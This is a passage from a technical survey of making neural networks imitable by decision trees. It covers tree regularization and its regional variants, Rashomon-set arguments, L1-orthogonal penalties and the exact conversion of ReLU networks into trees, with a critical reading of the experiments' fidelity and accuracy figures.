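Part of the trouble was that the models were, on average, between 9.5 and 13.8 points more accurate at recalling an attribute from a class name than at recognising it in an image. Mesabah and colleagues suggest choosing questions that a model can answer from the image, and allowing it to recover from an early mistake. An NBDT has both properties to some degree, since its tests come from distinctions the network already makes and soft inference does not rule out any class. These tests suit the network because nobody had to put them into words first, but that also means a reader can only guess what they distinguish.

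## Tree regularization: training a network that a small tree can imitate

Tree regularization trains a network so that an ordinary axis-aligned tree, whose tests a person can read directly, can imitate it. The tree supervision loss instead fits a network to a hierarchy of classes, whose tests still use unexplained features. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) introduced tree regularization mainly for medical prediction, so that a doctor could work through a prediction by hand. TREPAN and its successors imitate a network that has already been trained, and ordinary training does nothing to make a network easy to imitate. Tree regularization adds a penalty during training that grows with the average path length of a tree fitted to the network.

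### Choosing among equally accurate networks

The method relies on the premise that many different networks fit the same data about equally well. If that is true, training can produce a network that a small tree can imitate, with little loss in the network's accuracy. Wu and colleagues base this premise on the common observation that deep networks have several optima of similar accuracy, and they do not test it separately.

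Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give the idea a precise form. For a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, such as all networks of a certain shape, the Rashomon set contains every model whose training loss $\hat L$ is within a tolerance $\theta$ of the best:

$$\hat R(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat L(f) \le \hat L(\hat f) + \theta \}$$

Here $\hat f$ is the model in the class with the lowest training loss. For example, if the loss is the error rate, $\hat f$ errs on 10% of training examples, and $\theta$ is 0.05, then the Rashomon set contains every model in the class that errs on at most 15%. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of the class that falls in this set. The larger the set, the more likely it is to contain a model with another desirable property, such as simplicity.

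Semenova and colleagues prove versions of this under strong assumptions. One theorem assumes that the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are in the Rashomon set, a random sample of 526 contains at least one of them with probability above 99%. But small trees are not a random sample, and the ratios in the experiments were far below 1%, with large ones around $10^{-37}$ per cent.

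Another theorem, which doesn't rely on random sampling, assumes that every accurate complex model has a simple model close to it and that the loss changes only gradually as a model's output changes. For networks and small trees, the first assumption is almost what one would like to prove. Semenova and colleagues list results from approximation theory that can justify it, but these are little help with small trees. One of them covers functions that are constant on each of $N$ pieces, as a tree's output is, and guarantees an error that shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$ when there are $d$ features. Halving the guaranteed error takes $2^d$ times as many pieces, which is 4 times as many with two features and about 34 billion times as many with 35. A particular tree may have a much smaller error than this, but the result doesn't guarantee that a small tree will be accurate.

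Semenova and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that a simple and accurate model is more likely to exist for a dataset if very different algorithms do about equally well on it. They based this on running five algorithms on 38 datasets, nearly all of them tabular, and estimating the Rashomon ratio from random trees of depth seven. Where the ratio was largest, the five algorithms' training results were within about five percentage points of one another. None of the five was a neural network, although *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) includes neural networks among the algorithms to compare when it repeats the rule. Semenova and colleagues also warn that trees of depth seven may represent other models poorly on data such as images.

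Tree regularization can succeed completely only on problems that a small tree can solve, because a small tree that agrees with an accurate network everywhere is just as accurate as the network. On those problems, one could look for the tree directly. On all other problems, the network has to lose accuracy, or the tree has to be large or unfaithful.

### The penalty

Training normally minimises a loss that measures how far the network's predictions $\hat y$ are from the true labels $y$. Wu and colleagues add a second term:

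$$\min_W \; \sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{loss}\big(y_n, \hat y(x_n, W)\big) + \lambda\, \Omega(W)$$

Here $W$ is the network's weights, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\Omega(W)$ is the average path length of a tree that imitates the network. L1 and L2 penalties instead set $\Omega(W)$ to the sum of the weights' absolute values or squares, respectively. They make a network smoother or sparser, but not necessarily easier for a tree to imitate.

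The algorithm for $\Omega(W)$ has four steps:

1. Run the network on the training inputs and round each predicted probability to 0 or 1.
2. Fit a decision tree to these labels with a standard CART-style algorithm.
3. Prune the tree from the leaves towards the root, removing a node whenever this lowers the squared error on validation data.
4. Count the tests that each training input meets in the tree, and return the mean.

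A minimum leaf size also keeps the tree small. Each leaf had to hold at least 1,000 examples in the medical experiments and 5,000 in the speech experiment.

To see how $\lambda$ works, suppose there are 1,000 training examples, half of them positive, and three candidate networks. The first fits the data best but needs a long tree to imitate it. The second fits slightly worse and needs a short one. The third gives every input a probability of 50%, so its loss is 0.693 per example and its tree is a single leaf.

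| Network | Loss | Path length | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 10 | Total at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, long tree | 300 | 12 | 312 | 420 | 1,500 |
| Slightly less accurate, short tree | 320 | 5 | 325 | 370 | 820 |
| Constant | 693 | 0 | 693 | 693 | 693 |

Training should favor the accurate network at $\lambda = 1$, the one with the short tree at $\lambda = 10$, and the constant at $\lambda = 100$. A useful $\lambda$ lies between the extremes, and in practice people find it by training many networks with different values.

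### A second network that predicts the path length

Gradient descent cannot use $\Omega(W)$ directly, for much the same reason that it cannot train a tree with hard thresholds. A tiny change in the weights usually changes none of the rounded predictions, so the path length stays constant and its gradient is zero. When a prediction does flip, the path length can jump.

Wu and colleagues solve this by training a second, separate network to predict the path length from the weights. It takes the complete list $W$ as its input and returns an estimate $\hat\Omega(W)$. Because this estimate changes smoothly with $W$, it has a gradient, and training uses it in place of the true path length. To train the predictor, they collect $J$ weight vectors, fit a tree for each to find its true path length, and minimise the squared error:

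$$\min_\xi \; \sum_{j=1}^{J} \big(\Omega(W_j) - \hat\Omega(W_j, \xi)\big)^2 + \epsilon \lVert \xi \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\xi$ stands for the predictor's weights, and the last term keeps them small. $J$ was typically 50 for the artificial datasets and 100 for the real ones.

One hundred examples are very little data for training the predictor. It has a single hidden layer of 25 units, but it takes every weight in the main network as an input. The largest sepsis network has 41,400 weights, so the predictor's first layer has more than a million. Wu and colleagues describe the predictor as much smaller than the network, but although it has far fewer hidden units, it has more weights. With 100 examples, it can learn how path length varies along at most 100 of the 41,400 directions in weight space. It can't learn a general rule for predicting a tree's size from a network's weights. At best, it learns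 how path length varies near the weights that training has recently visited.

Early in training, the predictor has few weight vectors to learn from, so Wu and colleagues add random ones, along with others from networks trained separately without the penalty, starting from different random weights. Later, the oldest examples are out of date, so they keep only those from a moving window of recent epochs (passes through the training data) and retrain the predictor at regular intervals. Plots show that, with these measures, the predicted path length follows the true one during training. A predictor with 100 hidden units overfitted. It was extremely accurate for a few iterations, then quickly got worse.

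In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) also tried to avoid the predictor by estimating gradients from small perturbations and by using search methods that need no gradient. These alternatives either took too much computation or tended to get stuck in poor solutions that depended on the starting point. The researchers also identified noise in the path lengths. Tree-fitting software often makes random choices, so one network can give trees with different path lengths, and a tree can contain extra splits that lengthen its paths without changing its answers. Fixing the random seed and pruning more strictly reduce this noise.

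### A short tree is not necessarily a faithful one

The objective penalizes the network's error on the true labels and the tree's path length, but not disagreement between the network and the tree. Wu and colleagues write that they fix the settings of the tree-fitting step so that the tree has to model the network well, but the minimum leaf size and the pruning both still let the two disagree.

Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, and the network assigns the positive class to four separate pockets of 100 examples each. Every leaf must hold at least 1,000 examples, so even a leaf that contained all four pockets would have a negative majority. The tree then predicts "negative" everywhere and misses all 400 positives. These errors do not raise the penalty, so a network can keep intricate behaviour without a higher penalty if that behaviour is too fine for the tree to capture.

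The penalty also has a trivial minimum, because a constant classifier needs no tests. According to the 2019 paper, networks under a strong penalty tend to collapse to a single label. The 2017 paper's speech results include a worse outcome. At $\lambda = 7{,}000$, the network had an AUC of 0.51, about the same as random guessing, yet the tree that imitated it still applied nine tests to an average input. A constant classifier would have had almost the same AUC with no tests, so training had failed to find even the trivial solution, perhaps because the learned predictor gave it a poor direction to follow.

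### The parabola

Wu and colleagues first demonstrated the method on an artificial problem with two features. They drew 500 points evenly from the unit square (the appendix gives 200) and labelled a point positive if it lay above the curve $y = 5(x - 0.5)^2 + 0.4$. They then flipped the labels of 10% of the points in a band around the curve and held out 30% of the data for testing. The network had hidden layers of 100, 100 and 10 units; they do not state its activation function. They deliberately chose a network this large, with about 11,400 weights for 350 training points, so that it would overfit.

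They trained it with an L1, L2 or tree penalty, each at many strengths. Among networks whose imitating tree had an average path length between 0 and 5, those trained with the tree penalty had a higher AUC than the others. Strong L1 and L2 penalties made the boundary nearly straight, which fits a parabola badly. Under the tree penalty, the boundary became a few horizontal and vertical steps, which a tree can copy with few tests.

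The parabola is a favourable case because a small tree can approximate it well. One such tree predicts "positive" when $y$ is above 0.49 and $x$ is between 0.24 and 0.76. It has three tests, four leaves and an average path length of about 1.9, and it agrees with the true curve on 93% of the square. The penalty therefore only has to steer the network towards something like this tree.

### Synthetic sequences, patients and speech

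The remaining experiments use gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Their units apply sigmoid and tanh functions and multiply the results together, so they are not ReLU networks and their outputs are not piecewise affine. The method needs only a network with a gradient and would also work on a ReLU network, but these experiments don't measure how well.

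The trees appear to test only measurements from the current step, while the GRU can also use earlier ones. If so, no tree of any size could match the network wherever its output depends on those earlier measurements.

The synthetic task has 100 sequences of 50 steps, with 14 yes/no features at each step. Seven of the features come from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between a few hidden states, each with its own probabilities of turning each feature on. The other seven come from an unrelated process and don't affect the label. The label is positive when the first process is in its first state and the first feature is on. With the tree penalty, the network reached an AUC of about 0.9 when its tree had an average path length of 10. Networks with L1 or L2 penalties reached that AUC only when their trees had average path lengths above 25.

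With stronger regularization, the imitating tree shrank to one rule, which predicts "positive" if the first and fourth features are on and the fifth is off. Wu and colleagues call this consistent with the true rule, and it ignores all the noise features. But in the first state, the fourth feature is on only half the time. If the process draws its features independently, the tree misses about half of the true positives.

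The sepsis data cover 11,786 intensive-care patients, with 35 vital signs and laboratory results for each hour. (The paper lists 294 test patients, but the training and validation sets leave 2,947, so a digit has probably dropped out.) The network predicts five outcomes together: death in hospital, death within 90 days, the need for mechanical ventilation, and two measures of treatment with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. At path lengths between 2 and 10, the AUC was 0.05 to 0.1 higher with the tree penalty than with L1 or L2. The appendix gives exact figures for a network with 100 units, including the path lengths summed over the five outcomes:

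| Model | AUC, ventilation | AUC, death in hospital | Summed path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, no penalty | 0.878 | 0.733 | 94.2 |
| GRU, λ = 70 | 0.881 | 0.736 | 61.0 |
| GRU, λ = 2,000 | 0.834 | 0.723 | 48.2 |
| GRU, λ = 5,000 | 0.675 | 0.655 | 26.1 |
| GRU, λ = 8,000 | 0.503 | 0.530 | 13.4 |
| Decision tree trained on the labels | 0.851 | 0.702 | 76.2 |
| Logistic regression | 0.824 | 0.698 | 32.5 |

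A moderate penalty cut the path length by a third without reducing accuracy, which is good evidence that equally accurate networks can differ in how easy they are to imitate. Halving the path length lowered AUC by about four points on ventilation and one on death in hospital. Past that point, accuracy fell quickly, and at $\lambda = 5{,}000$ the network ranked patients worse than logistic regression did.

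The HIV data cover 53,236 patients, with 40 features recorded every four to six months and 15 outcomes. The tree penalty improved AUC by 0.03 to 0.15 over L1 and L2 for predicting a dangerously low count of CD4 immune cells, at path lengths of 10 to 15. For predicting whether patients would have trouble taking their medication, the gain was 0.03 to 0.05 at path lengths of 19 to 25, and all the methods did badly with shorter trees.

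The speech task uses TIMIT, a collection of sentences read aloud by 630 speakers. The network detects stop sounds, such as "b" and "g", from 26 acoustic features. Without a penalty, a network with 75 units had an AUC of 0.962 and a path length of 69. At a path length of 28, its AUC was 0.900, better than the 0.867 of a directly trained tree with a path length of 59. But at a path length of 23, the AUC fell to 0.747, below the 0.775 of logistic regression.

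The rule of thumb from Semenova and colleagues fits this pattern fairly well. On death in hospital, logistic regression, a decision tree and a GRU without the penalty had AUCs between 0.70 and 0.76 (apart from a GRU with one unit), and shortening the tree reduced performance only slightly. On speech, the AUCs ranged from 0.77 to 0.96, and shortening the tree reduced performance a lot. This is only a rough check, because the original rule uses training errors and these are test AUCs.

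Wu and colleagues count a tree with an average path length of up to 25 as small enough to work through by hand. This limit is generous compared with TREPAN's trees, which had at most 15 internal nodes in total, so no path could be longer than 15. The speech trees must also be very lopsided. If they were fitted to all 2.3 million training steps, the minimum leaf size allows at most about 450 leaves, and a balanced tree of that size needs at most nine tests to reach any leaf. Their average path length of 28 implies that many of the tests split off a small group and pass the rest on, so a reader has to remember a long list of exceptions.

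Wu and colleagues also combined a GRU with a hidden Markov model, so that the GRU only had to correct the hidden Markov model's errors. On ventilation, this hybrid reached an AUC of 0.88 at a path length of 28, compared with 60 for the GRU alone. However, the tree imitates only the GRU's contribution. On speech, the hybrid had an AUC of 0.91 at a path length of zero, where the GRU's contribution was constant and the hidden Markov model made all the predictions. A reader of these trees must also understand a hidden Markov model with up to 50 states, and the path length does not measure that effort.

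### Fidelity, repeated runs and training time

The trees agreed with their networks on 81% of test examples for death in hospital, 84% for CD4 count, 85% for speech, 90% for ventilation, and 93% for death and the onset of AIDS in the HIV data. Wu and colleagues do not report how often the networks predicted each class, so these figures can't be compared with those for a one-leaf tree, which always predicts the same class. If the network predicted death in hospital on fewer than 19% of the examples, a one-leaf tree predicting survival would have matched it more often than the fitted tree did.

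The 2019 paper calls a fidelity of 1 "undesirable" in some sense, because the network should be free to behave in a more complex way on examples where a small tree would predict poorly. It also acknowledges that a small tree faithful to the network over the whole input space may not exist, so its second half fits a separate tree to each region.

The trees were fairly stable under a strong penalty. On the synthetic task, Wu and colleagues trained ten networks from different random weights, and seven of the ten trees had exactly the same structure. The other three had the same splits plus some extra branches. (The 2017 paper gives $\lambda$ for this test as 7,000 in the text and 1,000 in the appendix.) With a very weak penalty of 0.01, the trees varied widely in size and shape. Retraining the network each time makes this a harder test than the one Bastani and colleagues ran, since they extracted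 every tree from the same model. But the task is easier, because yes/no features leave no threshold to choose, and small trees have fewer ways to differ.

The penalty slows training because it requires fitting many trees. For a network with 10 units on a single ordinary processor, an epoch on the speech data took 3,977 seconds with the tree penalty and 2,116 without it. Wu and colleagues conclude that the method takes less than twice as long, but on the sepsis data an epoch took 2,015 seconds with the penalty and 822 without it, nearly two and a half times as long. The times with the penalty include retraining the predictor, which is necessary only about once every 25 epochs. Spread over 25 epochs, the extra time on speech is about 75 seconds per epoch.

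### What a clinician saw in the trees

Wu and colleagues showed the sepsis trees to a specialist in treating the condition. The tree for mechanical ventilation tested the share of oxygen in the air the patient received, breathing rate, carbon dioxide, and arterial oxygen level. He found this sensible because all four relate to how well a patient is breathing. He said the trees helped him understand what the models might be doing, and so decide whether to trust them.

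The tree for death in hospital made stranger predictions, giving a high risk to some young patients with no organ failure and a low risk to other young patients with organ failure. This led to hypotheses about unrecorded variables that had affected training. Wu and colleagues argue that a list of the most influential features could not have prompted such reasoning. This seems right, because the predictions are odd in how they combine age with organ failure.

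But the strange branches may reflect a poor fit between the tree and the network rather than the network's own behavior. Fidelity is lowest for death in hospital, where a tree of this kind disagrees with its network on almost one example in five. (The fidelity figures come from networks with 50 units and the trees in the paper from one with 100, so the exact rate may differ.) Running the network on the young patients in those branches would test this, much as Bastani and colleagues checked the nail-infection rule against their forest, but Wu and colleagues do not report doing so. The specialist's approval of the ventilation tree has a similar weakness, because a tree can test sensible variables and still describe the network poorly.

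### Whose accuracy the plots show

In the plots of accuracy against path length, each point for a network pairs the network's AUC with the average path length of the tree that imitates it. For decision trees trained directly on the labels, both numbers describe the same tree. The plots are good evidence that the penalised networks are often more accurate than directly trained trees with a similar average path length. But someone who works through the imitating tree by hand gets that tree's accuracy, which neither paper reports.

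The fidelity figures only loosely limit the accuracy gap between the network and the tree, since at 90% fidelity either could be more accurate by up to ten percentage points. If the network is five points more accurate, it is right and the tree wrong on 7.5% of inputs, and the reverse holds on 2.5%. The network's advantage, which was the reason for using it, therefore comes entirely from inputs on which the tree misdescribes it.

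The imitating tree could still be better than a tree of the same size grown on the true labels. A network can smooth over errors in the labels, such as the flipped points around the parabola, and give the tree-fitting algorithm a cleaner target. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four datasets tested, and Frosst and Hinton's soft trees improved when they learned from a network. But neither result involves a network trained under a path-length penalty, which may make the network itself less accurate. Scoring both kinds of tree on the same test patients at the same path length would settle the question and take little work.

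In the sepsis results, a tree trained directly on the labels predicted ventilation with an AUC of 0.851, against 0.834 for the network trained at $\lambda = 2{,}000$, which produced the trees that the specialist read. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the direct tree was part of a longer set of trees, with a summed path length of 76 against 48. Still, a hospital that could accept the longer tree would get better ventilation predictions than from the penalised network, and the tree would be an exact account of how those predictions were made. For death in hospital, the network did better than the direct tree, with an AUC of 0.723 against 0.702.

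A hospital that prefers the network can run the imitating tree beside it. When the two agree on a patient, the doctor can read the path through the tree as a plausible reason for the network's prediction. At a fidelity of 0.90 they disagree on one prediction in ten, but the doctor can at least see that the tree does not explain those predictions.

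## Regional trees and other penalties that make a network easier to imitate

When a tree disagrees with its network on one patient in ten, most of those patients may belong to the same group. Tree regularization can encourage this, because it penalizes the tree's average path length over all the training inputs. Suppose 90% of patients are medical and 10% surgical, and the tree applies 4 tests to an average medical patient and 12 to an average surgical one, for an overall average of 4.8. If the network starts giving every surgical patient the same prediction, the average falls to about 3.6, which cuts the penalty by a quarter even though the network no longer distinguishes between surgical patients.

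*Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) divides the inputs into regions before training and fits a separate tree in each. A single network still makes all the predictions, but the penalty pushes it to be simple in every region. In the medical experiments, the regions followed doctors' advice. One set of regions split intensive-care patients into three groups by SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, and another grouped them by which of five care units they were in. For HIV patients, the regions were four ranges of immune-cell count.

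Wu and colleagues say it is essential that people can understand the regions, but for four public datasets they defined the regions with k-means clustering, which assigns each input to the nearest of five centres. When an input has 14 features, a person cannot easily tell which centre is nearest, and therefore which tree applies.

### Combining the path lengths into one penalty

The obvious penalty is the sum of $\Omega_r$, the average path length of the tree in region $r$, over all regions. If the regions are equally large, this is essentially the global penalty applied to a tree whose first split separates the regions, and it has the same weakness. If the path lengths are 2 and 6, removing both tests from the easy region lowers the sum as much as removing two from the hard one. In a two-region demonstration, training with this penalty led to a single predicted class throughout one region.

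Penalizing only the longest path length, $\max_r \Omega_r$, avoids this, because simplifying the easy region no longer lowers the penalty. (The paper calls this an $L_0$ norm, which normally counts non-zero entries, but the maximum is the $L_\infty$ norm.) But this penalizes only one region at a time. While training simplifies that region, another becomes more complex because this improves accuracy, and then their roles reverse. On the public datasets, training took around 900 epochs to settle, nine times as many as with the other penalties.

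The final method uses sparsemax, a function that turns the path lengths into weights:

$$p_r = \max(\Omega_r - \tau, 0)$$

Here $\tau$ is the number that makes the weights add up to 1. For path lengths of 3.0, 2.6 and 2.0, $\tau$ is 2.3 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The more common softmax function would give 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18, so it would still penalize the simplest region. Wu and colleagues tried softmax and found that it oversimplified some regions, as the sum does.

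No weight can exceed 1, so $\tau$ is at least the longest path length minus 1, and any region whose paths are at least one test shorter than the longest gets zero weight. Sparsemax therefore behaves like the maximum until a second region comes within one test of the longest. It then penalizes both regions, which should reduce the swapping. Sparsemax reached almost the same results as the maximum in about a tenth of the epochs.

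### Training a predictor for each region

The regional method needs a separate path-length predictor for each region. Wu and colleagues found that even a single predictor was very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and that repeated runs often produced different solutions.

The predictors also train on 100 to 1,000 artificial weight vectors, each a randomly weighted average of recent ones. Fitting trees to the network each vector defines gives its true path lengths. These extra examples lowered the predictors' mean squared error from 0.069 to 0.015. In a separate comparison, fixing the random seed of the tree-fitting software lowered it from 0.116 to 0.024.

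The mixtures only cover the area that training has already visited, though, and a network whose weights change quickly soon leaves it. In a 2019 preprint, Wu and colleagues report that with a high learning rate the path lengths swung between high and low, while the predictors in effect memorised the previous epoch's values.

### What regional penalties achieved

The clearest numbers come from an artificial problem with two features. The true pattern is five rectangles side by side, each 1 wide and 0.5 high, with the first three slightly lower than the last two. The networks trained on 250 points, 5% of which had flipped labels. Each region was the vertical strip containing one rectangle.

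| Penalty | Test accuracy | Average path length in the regions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| L2 | 85.5% | 16.1 |
| Global tree | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| Regional, sum | 91.7% | 10.1 |
| Regional, maximum | 92.9% | 8.1 |
| Regional, sparsemax | 93.1% | 8.2 |

The regional penalties gained more than seven points over the global one, but their trees had somewhat longer paths. This gain is weaker evidence against a single tree than it seems. If the positive examples are those inside the rectangles, one test can separate the first three rectangles from the last two, and two tests of height then determine the class. A global tree with six leaves and at most three tests per path would therefore classify every example correctly. Training with the global penalty did not find this tree, though Wu and colleagues concede that very careful tuning might have. The regional penalties were also given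 the borders between regions, and their trees still averaged eight tests when two would have been enough.

On the public datasets, the networks had six layers and used leaky ReLU units, which output a small multiple of $z$ instead of zero when $z$ is negative. These networks are still piecewise affine. The researchers scored every network by fitting a separate tree in each of the five clusters, whichever penalty it was trained with. In the plotted results, regional penalties gave higher $F_1$ scores than the global penalty at path lengths of 3 to 6 on bank marketing, 4 to 7 on telescope signals, 5 to 8 on census incomes and 3 to 4 on wine quality. Slightly strengthening the L2 or global penalty often made the network predict a single class. The bank result is weak evidence, since no model there had an $F_1$ much above 0.2.

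Wu and colleagues also tried the global penalty with the region's number as an additional feature, and it did no better. This suggests that the gain comes from how the penalty treats the regions, not merely from knowing where they are. However, path length makes the regional method look simpler than it is, because it leaves out the work of finding the right region, and a reader who wants to understand the whole network has to read five trees.

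The intensive care task was to predict which of four treatments a patient was receiving. Regional penalties gave the best AUC over some range of path lengths for every treatment and for the four HIV outcomes in the plots. The trees also differed greatly between regions. For patients with high SOFA scores, a single test of consciousness reproduced all 11,903 of the network's ventilation predictions shown in the tree. For patients with low scores, the tree had three tests of inspired oxygen and blood oxygen.

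According to the counts printed in that second tree, it matches the network on 92.6% of 8,676 records, but a single leaf that always predicts "no ventilation" would match on 86.2%. The network predicts ventilation for 1,197 records, and the tree misses 469 of them. A doctor who relied on this tree would have no explanation for almost two in five of the network's positive predictions in the low-risk group, even though the tree's fidelity is above the method's average.

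That average was 89% across six datasets, with individual results from 87.6% on wine to 91.0% on census incomes. The researchers give no one-leaf baseline for any of the datasets.

An intensive-care specialist who read nine of the regional trees said the regions matched how he already grouped patients. He also suggested new regions that combined SOFA score with ventilation status. An HIV specialist compared two trees for one high-risk group, one from the regularized network and one trained directly on the labels, and preferred the first because it used more genetic information about the virus. These are single opinions, and neither doctor had to predict what the network would do.

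The extra computation depends on how often the predictors need retraining. On the intensive-care data, an epoch with an L2 penalty took 2.4 seconds. Preparing the examples and retraining the predictors took another 27.3 seconds for the global penalty and 46.5 seconds for five regions. Regional training would take about 20 times as long as L2 training if the predictors were retrained every epoch, and about three times as long if they were retrained every ten epochs.

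### What the journal version adds

In the 2021 journal version of *Optimizing for Interpretability*, Wu and colleagues compared the accuracy of the imitating trees with that of trees CART grew on the true labels, which the earlier papers on the global penalty had not done. For predicting vasopressor use in intensive care, the imitating trees had a higher AUC at short path lengths, most clearly in the middle of the range. Someone who works through such a tree by hand can therefore get better predictions than from an ordinary tree of similar path length. The comparison covers only one outcome, but it is the most direct evidence that regularizing a network can be a good way to grow a tree.

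Wu and colleagues also tried penalizing the number of nodes instead of the average path length. This did worse than both the global and the regional path-length penalties. As the penalty's strength increased, the network jumped from a complex solution to a nearly trivial one, with few useful solutions in between. They suggest that the number of nodes varies more than path length and is harder for a predictor to learn.

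Another extension applies the global penalty to images. A tree that tests single pixels would be unreadable, so the researchers divide each image into grids of 4, 16, 64 and more boxes and have the tree test the average brightness of a box. The network still takes the pixels as input. It used GELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, so it was not piecewise affine. On handwritten digits and on photographs of clothing, the tree penalty gave higher accuracy than L1, L2 or a directly trained tree at short and medium path lengths. Without any penalty, the network was more than ten points more accurate than the directly trained tree. The boxes show which parts of the image the tree used, but a reader still has to work out why the brightness of those parts matters.

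In 2017, the researchers accepted paths of up to 25 tests as readable, but in the journal version they say that a tree averaging more than 20 would be extremely hard or impossible for a person to follow. The speech experiment failed by that standard, because the penalty could only reduce the path length from about 60 to 30 before the network lost too much accuracy.

### L1-orthogonal regularization

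A cheaper approach is to penalize the weights directly, without fitting any tree during training. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, use the penalty

$$\Omega(W) = \lambda_1 \sum_l \lVert W_l \rVert_1 + \lambda_{\text{orth}} \sum_l \lVert W_l^{\top} W_l - I \rVert_1$$

where each column of $W_l$ holds the incoming weights of one unit in layer $l$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a matrix's entries. The L1 term pushes weights towards zero. A first-layer unit with only one non-zero weight switches on at a threshold of a single feature, as a test in an axis-aligned tree does. The orthogonal term keeps the units from all using the same feature.

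For two units and two features, weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) are sparse and orthogonal, so the L1 term is 2 and the orthogonal term is 0. If both units have weights (1, 0), the L1 term is still 2 but the orthogonal term rises to 2. Weights of (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) are orthogonal but not sparse, so the orthogonal term is 0 but the L1 term is 2.8.

Low penalties do not guarantee that a tree can copy the boundary, because later layers combine the units. If both features lie between 0 and 1 and the output weights for the first pair are about 0.7 and −0.7, both penalties stay low. Yet the network predicts "positive" when $x_1 > x_2$, the diagonal rule that an axis-aligned tree can only approximate in steps.

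Schaaf and colleagues tested ReLU networks on the parabola and seven real datasets, with between 150 and 100,000 examples. They could not get the original tree regularization to shorten the trees reliably on five of the eight, so they compared it with the L1-orthogonal penalty on only the other three. Tree regularization took 30 to 73 times as long on those three. On the parabola, it took 2,842 seconds, compared with 43 seconds for the L1-orthogonal penalty.

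Tree regularization was clearly better on the parabola, where it was the only method to combine short paths with a high AUC. Schaaf and colleagues attribute their penalty's poor result partly to the small number of features. The network's first layer also has 100 units, and at most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, so the orthogonal term can't come close to zero. On Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, the two methods did about equally well. On the real datasets, the combined penalty gave the best trade-off between AUC and path length, though sometimes only narrowly.

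The fidelity figures come from the shortest trees whose networks matched the AUC of an unpenalized network, averaged over five splits of the data:

| Dataset | L1-orthogonal | L1 only | Tree regularization | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parabola | 95% | 97% | 96% | 96% |
| Iris | 99% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| Breast cancer | 95% | 93% | 95% | 93% |
| Pima diabetes | 90% | 87% | – | 86% |
| Titanic survival | 94% | 93% | – | 89% |
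| Mushrooms | 98% | 98% | – | 98% |
| Census income | 95% | 95% | – | 94% |
| Hospital readmission | 92% | – | – | 81% |

The gain over no penalty reaches 11 points on hospital readmission, but the gain over L1 alone is never more than 3 points. Fidelity also rises as the penalty gets stronger, because the network becomes simpler. On census income, trees averaging 39 tests agreed with their networks on 95% of inputs, while trees averaging 1.7 tests agreed on almost all. On the mushroom data, a strong penalty produced a tree that tests only whether the mushroom has no odour. Schaaf and colleagues consider this tree too simple to explain much about the network, and prefer one averaging 6.1 tests.

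They also trained ten networks from different random weights and counted the test examples on which all ten trees agreed. On hospital readmission, at an average of 16 tests, each tree matched its own network on about 98% of examples, but all ten trees agreed on only 59%. This is a strict measure, because if each tree departed from a common answer on a random 5% of examples, all ten would agree on only 60%. Still, a tree can match its own network almost perfectly and be a poor guide to another network trained on the same data.

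### Asking only for a simple model around each input

The regional method is the same as the global one when there is a single region, and with one region per input it would require simplicity only around individual inputs. Two other training methods aim for something close to the latter. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set up training as a cooperative game. A simple model, which can be linear or a small tree, fits the network's outputs near an input, and training penalizes the network for the remaining mismatch. Plumb and colleagues' explanation-based regularization samples points around each input, fits a linear model to the network's outputs there, and adds that model's error to the training loss. Unlike tree regularization, both methods penalize infidelity directly, but they require fitting local models throughout training and produce a different small model for each neighbourhood instead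 of a single tree for the whole network.

In a ReLU network, a local linear model's error comes only from borders between activation regions, so penalising that error discourages large changes between neighbouring regions. The penalty does not limit the number of regions or the number of tests a tree would need to tell them apart.

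## Exact conversion of a ReLU network into a tree

A tree that separates all the activation regions can reproduce a ReLU network exactly. Its oblique tests come directly from the network's weights, so building it requires no labelled queries and no search for good splits. The main obstacle is the number of tests.

### Testing one unit at a time

The root tests whether the first unit in the first hidden layer is on, meaning that its weighted sum is positive. Both children test the second unit, all four grandchildren test the third, and so on through the layer. These units take weighted sums of the original features, so each test is an ordinary oblique test.

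A unit in the second layer adds up the outputs of the first layer instead. By this point, though, the path has settled which first-layer units are on. In the notation used earlier, with $b^{(0)}$ and $b^{(1)}$ for the constants, the sums in the second layer are

$$z^{(2)} = W^{(1)} D^{(1)} \left(W^{(0)} x + b^{(0)}\right) + b^{(1)}$$

On any one path, everything here except $x$ is a known number, so each sum is affine in the original features and the tree can test whether it is positive. Different results on the earlier tests give a different $D^{(1)}$, so the test for a given unit can vary between paths. In the six-unit network from Stargalla and colleagues, when $x$ is positive, the first unit of the second layer is on if $y > x$, but when $x$ is negative, it is on if $y > 0$.

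Later layers work the same way. Once the path has determined whether each unit is active, the leaf holds a single affine function that gives the network's output for every input that reaches it. A two-class classifier needs one more test to check whether this function is above zero.

Take the network

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) - 0.5$$

which predicts "positive" when $f(x) > 0$. The root tests whether $x_1 - x_2 > 0$. If so, the first unit is on and the second must be off, so there is no need to test it. What remains is $f(x) = x_1 - x_2 - 0.5$, and the last test on this branch is $x_1 - x_2 > 0.5$. On the other branch, the first unit is off and the second outputs $x_2 - x_1$, so the last test is $x_2 - x_1 > 0.5$. The tree has three oblique tests and four leaves, and it agrees with the network on every input. If it had tested both units on every path, it would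 have had seven tests and eight leaves.

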